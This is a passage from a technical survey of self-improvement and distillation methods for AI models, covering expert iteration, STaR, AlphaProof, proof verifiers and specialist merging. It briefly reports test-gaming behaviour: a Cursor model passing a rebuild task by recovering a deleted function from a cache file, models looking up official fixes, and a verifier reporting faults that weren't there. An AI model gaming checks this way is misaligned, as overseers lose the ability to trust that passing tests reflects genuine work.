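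### Search as the teacher in Hex and Go

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the name expert iteration and applied the method to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The expert was a slow tree search that simulated thousands of continuations before each move, and the apprentice was a neural network that chose a move at once. The apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the search analysed them, and a new apprentice learned to predict the search's results. The next search used that apprentice to decide which moves to examine first.

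Preliminary tests measured the two halves of the loop, distillation and amplification, separately. A network trained to imitate a plain search won 87 of 162 games against it, so distillation had preserved the search's strength with a fraction of the computation. Amplification then produced a stronger player, as a search guided by that network won 97% of its games against the plain search. The guidance halved the search's speed, but the extra time alone doesn't explain the gain, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original.

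Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned to predict how the search divided its simulations among all the moves. The second network was no better at predicting the chosen move, but it played about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Hinton's soft targets have the same advantage, since the student also learns from them how good the alternatives were.

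The finished program beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion, in 75.3% of games when both ran the same number of simulations. This wasn't clearly a record, because a newer version of MoHex that wasn't available for testing was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board.

DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm for Go and ran it with about 100,000 times as much training computation. The resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, certainly did set a record. Its network learned to predict both the search's move probabilities and the winner of each game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated the program after 40 days and 29 million games against itself:

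| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

In a separate match at longer time limits, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. It needed search to play that well. Without search, its network rated below the 2015 program, having absorbed only part of what the search could do. But the program had used the same kind of search on the first day, when it was playing at random, so its progress over the 40 days came from training the network that guided the search.

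Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program did. Imitating people made it stronger at first but limited how strong it could become, and the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

### Amplification without a verifier

The rules of Go determine who won, but many questions have no such test. Christiano's version of the loop, iterated distillation and amplification, replaces AlphaGo Zero's search with a person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to the model M. The person might split a hard question into parts, ask M about each part and combine the answers. Training M to imitate Amp(M) gives the person a better assistant for the next round.

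Christiano and colleagues call this closely related to expert iteration, except that it has no external reward function. Nothing filters out wrong answers, so the method relies on the person and the model together being right more often than the model alone. It also needs M's mistakes on parts of a question not to accumulate in the full answer. Their experiments showed it could learn complex behaviour efficiently, but only in algorithmic environments, which are much tidier than the questions that motivated the idea.

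### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it and repeated the process until the score levelled off.

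By itself, this loop stalls because problems the model never solves add no training examples. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked for reasoning that led there. They then deleted the hint from the training example, so that the model appeared to have solved the problem unaided. One round of this raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

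On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the scores were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J shown worked examples, no further training | 36.6% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 73.0% |

STaR thus brought a model close to the score of a much larger one, but it did not raise the best score available. The method also requires a model that already has some ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving this way even on arithmetic.

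Multiple-choice questions also weaken the verifier, because a random guess among five options passes 20% of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 44% right, and nearly a third of the solutions that pass the filter are lucky guesses without sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature made this problem worse. Singh and colleagues later tried the hints but dropped them because the hints produced many more solutions with correct answers and faulty reasoning.

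*Beyond Human Data* applies the plain four-step loop to Google's PaLM 2 models, under the name ReST-EM. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method improved test accuracy by 5.94 points for a smaller model and 6.34 for the largest. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the largest model went from 41% after the second round to 41.9% after the third. On APPS, a set of coding problems, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered the score.

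Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily in both cases, which suggests that the models were overfitting, or learning those particular problems too closely. Test performance suffered sooner on APPS, which had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH.

Several rounds still seem better than one large one. When Singh and colleagues collected three times as many solutions from the original model and trained on them once, the score was 40.3%. The differences are small, though, and come from single training runs. In another test, using 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than using 2,000, which they said might be due to variation between runs.

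The majority-vote results resemble AlphaGo Zero's. Amplifying the original PaLM 2 model by taking the most common of 64 answers gave it a score of 44.02% on MATH. After three rounds of distillation, the trained model's score with a single answer was still lower, at 41.9%, but it reached 48.82% with a majority vote over 64 answers.

### AlphaProof and machine-checked proof

Mathematical proof suits the loop well because a computer can check every step. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a small program called the kernel that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with the method behind AlphaGo Zero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's network of 3 billion parameters, which proposes the next step of a proof and estimates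 how much work remains. A tree search tries out the proposals in Lean, and the network then trains on the results.

Go has an endless supply of positions, but few mathematical problems had been written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini therefore translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, often several for each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so even a bad translation was useful because it still gave AlphaProof a legitimate problem.

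For the hardest targets, the system repeated the whole loop on a single problem. It generated a large set of simpler or more general variants, trained on those it could settle, and returned to the original. More computation per problem raised its scores on past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and on held-out problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates:

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
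|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 processor-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 processor-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 processor-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 processor-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. This was the first medal-level result by an AI system.

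AlphaProof also gives direct evidence that the loop extended what the whole system could do, at least within the range tested. The final version solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. If training had only reduced the amount of search needed, the earlier versions should have caught up when given more of it.

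### A verifier that improves with the prover

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check proofs written this way. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and RL rewarded the verifier for predicting their scores. But the verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second model that judged whether the reported faults were real. That raised the average quality rating of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second model itself produced the ratings.

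The verifier's scores then became the reward for a prover, the model that writes the proofs. About a quarter of the prover's reward depended on how accurately it graded its own proofs, so it got a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for leaving it unmentioned.

As the prover improved, its remaining mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training data. To label this data, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the second model check any faults it reported. If the second model confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labelling, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

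Each round trained the verifier first and then initialized the prover from it. Between rounds, rejection sampling and SFT combined proving and verifying in one model, which became the next verifier. The loop therefore got its information partly from the experts' original scores and partly from the extra computation used for checking.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Human experts graded these proofs, which makes the results more convincing than the in-house tests graded by the model's own verifier. The scores also depended on heavy amplification, since for each problem the model began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Closed systems had already reached gold-medal level at the same IMO, so the Putnam score is the better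 candidate for a record. The evaluations cover only the finished model, so they don't show how much each exchange between prover and verifier contributed.

### Formal proof in 2026

According to the leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems had solved all 672 problems in the Lean version of PutnamBench by September 2026. AlphaProof's Putnam problems came from this public benchmark. These are complete systems with their own search methods, so their scores don't measure how much training on earlier proofs contributed.

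Amplification alone, through generating and checking answers at the time of use, has also produced new mathematics. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean solved the same Erdős problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones. A developer could train the next model on these verified proofs.

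AIProver, which translates human proofs into Lean, alternates between training the model with RL on the verifiers' feedback and automatically searching for better versions of the harness, the software through which the model uses its tools. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) reports that this raised the share of proofs translated faithfully within four attempts from 15.7% for the starting model to 36.7%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from training, because adding AIProver to Anthropic's Claude Code raised that system's score from 41.9% to 79.8% without retraining Claude.

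Even a proof that passes Lean's check may not prove the intended theorem, because the formal statement can differ from it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, notes that Lean itself has had a bug that let invalid proofs through, and recommends extra tests on Lean code written by AI.

### What the successful domains have in common

In Go and formal proof, checking an answer is far easier than finding it, and the check is independent of the model. Checking is also easier than finding for proofs in ordinary language, but DeepSeek had to build a good enough checker from expert scores and repeated verification. The model also has to succeed occasionally at first, or have help such as STaR's hints. In all of these systems, extra computation reliably produced better answers than the model's first attempt, so the next round had better answers to learn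 from.

The supply of problems matters too. AlphaGo Zero generated 29 million games and AlphaProof had 80 million statements, while ReST-EM's gains levelled off with a few thousand problems. The larger projects also had stronger search and far more computing power, so the supply of problems may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeekMath-V2 did well with only 17,503 problems, but it started from a much more capable model than ReST-EM's PaLM 2.

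The coding company Cursor also needed fresh problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company's model began to solve most of its training tasks during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. In one technique, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model sometimes found ways around the work, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Passing the tests showed that the program worked, but didn't prove that the model had written the missing part itself.

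### Learning from a hint

A pass-or-fail check gives little information about where a long attempt went wrong. In Cursor's example, a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the one mistake barely affects its final reward. To correct such mistakes, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, just before the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. For that one turn, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, alongside ordinary RL on the whole attempt.

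The hint makes the name of the missing tool less likely, so the correction falls mostly on that name. Cursor used the method on behaviours from coding style to communication, but it also changed several other things in Composer 2.5 and doesn't report the effect of the hints separately.

The 2026 literature calls this on-policy self-distillation. *VASPO* (2026) gives the standard loss, which can be written as:

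L = average over tokens t of D( π(· | hₜ, z) ‖ π(· | hₜ) )

Here hₜ is the problem plus everything the student has written so far, z is the hint, and D is KL divergence or a similar measure. Only the version without the hint is updated. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) attributes the method's popularity partly to the usual benefits of on-policy distillation and partly to not needing a second model as the teacher. STaR didn't need a second model either, but it trained on text that the hinted model wrote, so the student got no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

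The information now comes from the hint instead of the verifier. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists many hints researchers have tried, including full reference solutions, feedback on errors, instructions to be concise, and the majority answer from the model's own samples. When the hint is the majority answer, the model really is its own teacher, because the hint adds only the result of an earlier amplification, whereas a reference solution adds outside knowledge.

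A hint can also reveal too much. The student never sees the hint, so if D is the KL divergence above, the student can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over all the hints that could have come with the same text. Suppose a bug could be in either of two files and the hint names the right one. The teacher opens that file immediately. The student learns to open one of the files just as confidently, when it should have learned to look for clues first.

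*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, concludes that a hint becomes riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise the solution without learning how to reach it. It also reports that the same hints can help models tuned to follow instructions and harm models trained to reason at length. *Search-E1* (2026), a method for models that answer questions by searching for documents, limits this risk by taking its hint from another of the model's attempts. The teacher sees an outline of the searches in that attempt, but not the documents they found or the final answer. Search-E1 alternates this self-distillation with RL (GRPO) over several rounds, so that RL finds new ways of searching and distillation reinforces the useful ones.

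## How do developers merge several specialist models into one?

Training methods for proofs or coding improve one kind of skill, but developers usually want to sell a single model that does everything. RL in one domain often erodes skills the model gained in another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, measured the effect of training a model in several domains in sequence. They gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters RL in instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. For comparison, they trained three copies in one domain each. The model trained in sequence improved 98% as much as the specialist in instruction following, but only 57% as much as the specialist in mathematics. Its mathematics score fell while it was learning software engineering.

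Running RL on all the domains at once avoids the problem of order, but the domains need very different training. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a Korean model with 314 billion parameters. Software can often check the model's math answers directly, while a task in a computer terminal may take 100 turns and an hour. For spreadsheets and reports, another model compares the result with a reference document. Motif Technologies decided against a single RL run because these rewards differ so much in speed and reliability, and because trouble in one domain would spread to the others.

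In 2026, developers commonly make several copies of one general model, train each copy in a different domain, and distil them all into a single student of the same size.

### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on specialised examples and then training it with GRPO. It also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers, so that the final model can answer immediately or reason at length first.

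Some of these tasks have no simple check, so DeepSeek wrote grading rubrics for them and had the model being trained also act as the judge. RL improved both its judging and its answers, and DeepSeek needed only a small set of human annotations.

The previous model, V3.2, also drew on specialists, but they passed on their skills as text. They generated training data for the final model, which then went through a stage of RL on mixed domains. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The student writes its own answers and training minimises:

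L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th specialist, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. The formula sums over all the specialists, but DeepSeek intends the student to follow the relevant one, such as the coding specialist on a programming task. Several other developers send each problem to exactly one teacher. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that developers using any such recipe have to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it, and what to do when domains require conflicting behaviour.

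### Reverse KL

The order of the two models inside D_KL matters. At one position in the text, with v running over every token in the vocabulary, the divergence is:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_E) = Σ_v π_θ(v) log( π_θ(v) / π_E(v) )

This is called reverse KL because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas forward KL, which training on Hinton's soft targets minimises, uses the teacher's probability. Both are zero when student and teacher agree exactly, but they rank imperfect students differently.

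Suppose a mathematics specialist is about to start a solution. It is almost equally likely to choose algebra or geometry, both of which work, and it hardly ever guesses. Two students have learned from it imperfectly:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Guess | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

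Forward KL is lower for student B, which uses both good methods but guesses 30% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for student A, which has nearly stopped using geometry but rarely guesses. Reverse KL penalizes a student heavily for doing what the teacher avoids and much less for leaving out something the teacher does.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another Korean model, argues that merging needs reverse KL because it makes the student concentrate on the continuations its teacher is most confident in. The student may then lose a valid alternative, as student A did. By contrast, *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model that learns from four specialists using forward KL, computed on each teacher's 32 most probable tokens, with the remaining tokens treated as a single group.

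### One token or the whole vocabulary

A developer can estimate reverse KL with little compute from the one token the student generated, by taking the log of the student's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. For student B, the estimate is log(0.35/0.50), or −0.36, if it generates algebra, −0.34 for geometry, and +3.40 for a guess. Weighted by the student's probabilities, these average to the correct value of 0.78, but none of them is close to it, and 70% of the time the estimate is negative, which a KL divergence can't be.

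DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the sum over its whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Upstage does the same with its vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and calculates that storing the teacher's probabilities for one small batch would take about 26 gigabytes. To save space, both companies store only the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recompute the probabilities from it when needed. In Upstage's model, that output is 4,096 numbers per position, a 48th of the number of probabilities.

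Xiaomi and Motif Technologies use only the sampled token, although Motif's software can handle full distributions. The best evidence that this reduces the student's gains comes from the video company Kuaishou. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared each teacher and student on the teacher's top 32 tokens, with all other tokens grouped together, and the student gained 91.3% of what its specialists had gained. With only the sampled token, that fell to 72.6%. The specialists had drifted unusually far from the student, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. The result supports scoring more than one token, but not necessarily the whole vocabulary.

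### Why a score for every token is cheaper

If a 5,000-token solution fails because of one bad step, GRPO makes the sound steps less likely too, and the model needs many more attempts to learn which step was wrong. A teacher avoids most of this waste by scoring each token separately.

Distillation also needs fewer attempts per problem. GRPO has to compare a group of answers, but a teacher can score a single answer, even a failed one, so Upstage and Motif Technologies generate only one per problem. Scoring is also quick, because the teacher processes the finished text in parallel instead of writing its own. Ma and colleagues ran their teachers on separate machines while the student was still writing other answers, and found that the teachers added almost no time.

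In the Qwen3 experiment described earlier, distillation needed a tenth of the processor time that RL did. Thinking Machines Lab replicated the result with its own training software, matching RL on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute.

These savings don't include the training that produced the teacher. Qwen's teacher was a larger model that already existed, but a developer merging specialists must first train each one. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the specialists had already been through their own RL before distillation began. Distillation then matched them after about 25,000 examples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while RL on mixed domains needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each.

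Teams can also train separate specialists at the same time with different settings, and if one run fails, the others can continue.

### How the recipes differ

| Model | Teachers | Comparison at each token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | Reverse KL, whole vocabulary |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Reverse KL, whole vocabulary |
| Motif 3 | 7 | Reverse KL, sampled token |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists and the student itself | Reverse KL, sampled token, plus a reward for the result |
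| Micius-Flash | 4 | Forward KL, top 32 tokens |

The developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and Solar Open 2 disagree about whether the student should also get a reward for correct answers. Xiaomi adds one by default. For each token, the training signal is:

A = log( π_teacher / π_student ) + α A_outcome

A_outcome is an ordinary RL advantage, such as GRPO's, and α sets its weight. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi kept the outcome reward in its later MiMo-V2.5 so that no teacher's ability limits the student's.

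Upstage leaves the reward out. It argues that the specialists have already learned from such rewards, so adding them again is mostly redundant and could let the student exploit flaws in the scoring. Without rewards, it also needs only one answer per problem, so it can cover many more problems with the same computation. Upstage accepts that this gives up a chance to outdo the teachers, because it aims to match twelve already strong models, which cover reasoning, tool use, and preferences such as safety and admitting ignorance.

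Motif Technologies trained six of its seven teachers with RL and the seventh, for software engineering, with SFT on models' attempts at real programming tasks. It kept only the attempts that passed the tests, and threw out any in which the model had looked up the official fix.

Xiaomi also presents merging as one step in a loop. The merged student can go back into specialised RL to produce stronger teachers for the next student.

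### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

A teacher can also be an older version of the student. The Chinese model GLM-5 lost some ability as it went through several RL phases in sequence. Hugging Face reports that GLM-5's developers restored it with a final round of on-policy distillation from an earlier checkpoint. Thinking Machines Lab used the same method after fine-tuning a model on documents from a new domain. Distilling from the version before fine-tuning restored the behaviour the model had lost, and the model kept its new knowledge.

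NVIDIA combined the two approaches in Nemotron 3 Ultra. It used more than ten specialists and, as Liang and colleagues describe, an earlier checkpoint of the student for areas that no specialist covered. MiMo-V2.5 has a similar safeguard. A frozen copy of the student acts as the teacher on problems where the specialists would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

### How much the merged model keeps

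Xiaomi published scores for its 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash before and after merging. The benchmarks include HMMT, a mathematics tournament; SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues; and BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
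| HMMT, February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student roughly matched its specialists in mathematics and coding, but on BrowseComp it gained less than a third of the teacher's advantage. That teacher came from SFT, while the other four in the table came from RL. The student also lost 3.9 points on a creative writing test, for which the best available teacher was the student itself. The report therefore overstates the results when it says the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains."

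Ma and colleagues compared merging with the alternatives, using the same three specialists and starting model. The table shows the share of each specialist's improvement that the final model kept. A score of 0% means the final model is no better than the starting model, and 100% means it equals the specialist.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
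| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| RL on mixed domains | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

On-policy distillation had the best average and no weak domain, but its lead over mixed RL was small. In mathematics, the two differed by less than a fifth of a point across 60 competition problems, a negligible difference. On-policy distillation had its clearest advantage in software engineering, where it solved 50.4% of the issues, compared with 48.8% for mixed RL. SFT on the specialists' answers did well in instruction following but poorly in software engineering, perhaps because a student's own mistakes build up over long tasks.

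All these specialists came from the same checkpoint as the student, and Ma and colleagues found this important for stable training. Merging is harder when specialists have moved further from the student. Liang and colleagues worked with six specialists that had gone through extensive SFT as well as RL. Plain on-policy distillation kept only 30.0% of their average improvement, while the best method of combining their weights directly kept 42.3%. On business tasks requiring tools, the distilled student got worse.

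They raised the figure to 97.0% with several changes:

- They started the student from an average of its own weights and those of all the specialists. Merging weights gave a poor final model but a good starting point, because student and teachers then agreed more often about which tokens were likely.
- They trained on problems that a specialist solved and the student didn't. Random problems brought the student's probabilities closer to the teachers' but taught it less.
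- They gave every specialist equal weight. If every token counts equally, domains with long answers dominate the training.
- They added a frozen copy of the averaged starting model as another teacher, to protect what the student already knew.
- They finished with a short extra round aimed at general reasoning, the one skill that still lagged.

Removing either the frozen copy or the equal weighting reduced the merged model's share of the specialists' gains by about 30 percentage points. These differences are small in absolute terms, because the starting model averaged 70.10 on the benchmarks and the specialists 73.67, a gap of only 3.57 points. Plain distillation reached 71.17 and the full recipe 73.57.

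### Performance outside the training data

Most of these comparisons test the merged model on the same kinds of task that the specialists trained on. In a November 2026 ByteDance study, *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested students on other kinds of task too. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of problem. On harder, unfamiliar problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from. On tasks that combined two skills, they scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

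The first experiment used a very small model and artificial arithmetic problems, whose difficulty could be controlled exactly. The model first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then produced a teacher for problems with 11 to 14 operations, and a student learned from that teacher on the same range. On these problems, the student gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither had practised, it gained only 76% to 86%, so the teacher's ability to extend its skill to harder problems was only partly passed on.

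The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and three sets of mathematics problems. Two were familiar benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM8K, which has school-level word problems. The third set was unfamiliar competition problems from AMC and AIME.

| Training | Average change from the base model on unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|
| RL specialists | −11.4 points |
| Students of one RL specialist | −8.6 points |
| RL on mixed datasets | −15.7 points |
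| Students of several RL specialists | −11.2 points |
| Students of Qwen3-32B | −3.0 points |

Models distilled from RL specialists lost ability, but less than the specialists had, and merging caused smaller losses than mixed RL. Wang and colleagues also found that distillation changed the model's weights less than RL did. This may explain the smaller losses, but they haven't shown that it is the cause.

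The way they sorted the benchmarks builds some loss into the first row of the table. They counted a benchmark as familiar only if all three RL specialists kept more than 97% of the base model's score on it, so any benchmark on which a specialist had clearly got worse was unfamiliar by definition. The last row is better evidence. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, generally did better than the base model on the hard problems, but the students still got slightly worse at them. The narrow training data must have been part of the cause, since the teacher had the missing ability.

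For combined skills, they trained students on two skills separately and tested them on tasks that needed both:

| Skills | Combined test | Base model | Merged student | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and tool use | SWE-bench Verified | 6.63 | 8.05 | 9.84 |
| Coding and long documents | Code questions in LongBench-v2 | 44.00 | 44.00 | 58.00 |

In the second case, the student improved on every test of the separate skills but not on the combination. When the skills were mathematics and long documents, a third pairing, the student's score rose from 55.38 to 60.63 on one combined test and fell from 50.88 to 49.75 on the other. RL on mixed data did about as badly overall, so the difficulty isn't specific to distillation.

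The teachers in these tests were separately obtained models, generally stronger than the student, and not specialists branched from the same checkpoint. Some of the 18% to 24% shortfall may therefore reflect a weaker student, and it doesn't directly measure what DeepSeek or Xiaomi would lose by merging their own specialists. The comparison with the base model avoids this problem, and it showed little or no gain on combined tasks.

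Wang and colleagues tried three remedies, and broadening the training data worked best. They kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher and replaced a tenth of the GSM8K problems with problems from OpenR1, a more varied set. The student then beat the base model on all five mathematics benchmarks and matched its teacher on AIME when each had eight attempts per problem.

The second remedy was replay, in which the student also trains on unrelated problems, such as coding, with the base model as its teacher. For a student of the GSM8K specialist, replay improved scores on five of eight unfamiliar benchmarks. It raised the AIME 2025 score by 6.67 points to 67.50, above both the base model and the specialist, and lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.18 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to solving two more. The frozen teachers in Nemotron 3 Ultra and in Kuaishou's recipe serve much the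 same purpose.

The third was to edit the student's weights after training. Wang and colleagues compared the changes in the student's weights with those in the specialist's and partly removed the mismatch. This raised the AIME 2025 score from 60.83 to 65.00, still short of the base model's 65.83.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. The students had 8 billion parameters and trained on much narrower data than a leading developer would use. If broader data solves most of the problem, full-scale pipelines may already avoid much of it. But a small preliminary run with a 235-billion-parameter model gave no sign that the problem becomes minor as models grow. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat their main training runs, so some smaller differences could be due to chance.

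A last experiment suggests when RL may be the better way to combine skills. A tiny model learned two arithmetic operations separately, then was tested on the two in sequence. Students distilled from specialists improved quickly but levelled off at 80% to 90% accuracy, and mixed RL, after a short period of SFT, eventually overtook them. The students could only imitate imperfect teachers, while RL used a verifier to check which answers were right.

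## Where do earlier models' outputs enter pretraining?

RL and merging both start from a pretrained base model. Earlier models now help make that base model too, in four ways that differ in how much of the training content they supply.

| Use | Example | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Llama 2 for Llama 3 | The original documents |
| Rephrasing | Kimi K2 | The original documents, in a model's words |
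| Writing new material | Phi-4, Nemotron, Qwen3 | The model that writes it |
| Adding reasoning or agent traces | DeepSeek-V4 | Worked attempts at tasks, usually by a model |

### Filtering

Meta found that its older Llama models were good at recognising high-quality text. According to Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data*, it therefore used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected text for Llama 3. Running a large model over trillions of tokens would cost too much, so developers usually have it grade a sample of documents, then use those grades to train a small, fast classifier that scores the whole collection.

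Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose developer used earlier models to filter pretraining data but not to write it. Small classifiers sorted documents by topic, quality and educational value, and language models judged the harder cases. Language models also extracted the useful text from some web pages, but they could only keep or delete passages, so no text they generated entered the training data.

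If an earlier model filters pretraining data and keeps one document in eight, its selection adds at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information per document kept, by the same calculation as for a verifier. Filtering can greatly improve the average quality of the text, but it can't add a fact or a proof that nobody had written down. It may also discard good documents that the earlier model was too weak to rate correctly.

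### One document, rephrased

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, had models rewrite existing documents for pretraining. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested two common styles of rewriting, one in clear encyclopedic prose and the other as questions and answers. An invented forum post shows what each style does:

| Version | Text |
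|---|---|
| Original | "up at 3000m water boils at like 90 not 100!! less air pushing down. pasta takes AGES. click here 4 recipes" |
| Clear prose | "At an altitude of 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C because the air pressure is lower. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook." |
| Question and answer | "Why does pasta cook slowly at 3,000 metres? The lower air pressure makes water boil at about 90 °C, so the pasta cooks at a lower temperature." |

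The rewrite removes the advertisement, adds units, and corrects the grammar. It also makes explicit the link between the boiling point and the pasta, which readers of the post had to infer. The question gives the student practice retrieving the fact from a different starting point, one a user is likely to begin from.

Neither version contains a new measurement. If the post had said 80 °C, a faithful rewrite would have repeated the mistake. A less faithful one might have corrected it, but only because the rewriting model had learned the right figure elsewhere. In general, if W is some fact about the world, X the document, G the rewriting model and Y the new text, then

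I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X, G)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The rewrite can't reveal more about the world than the document and the model together already did.

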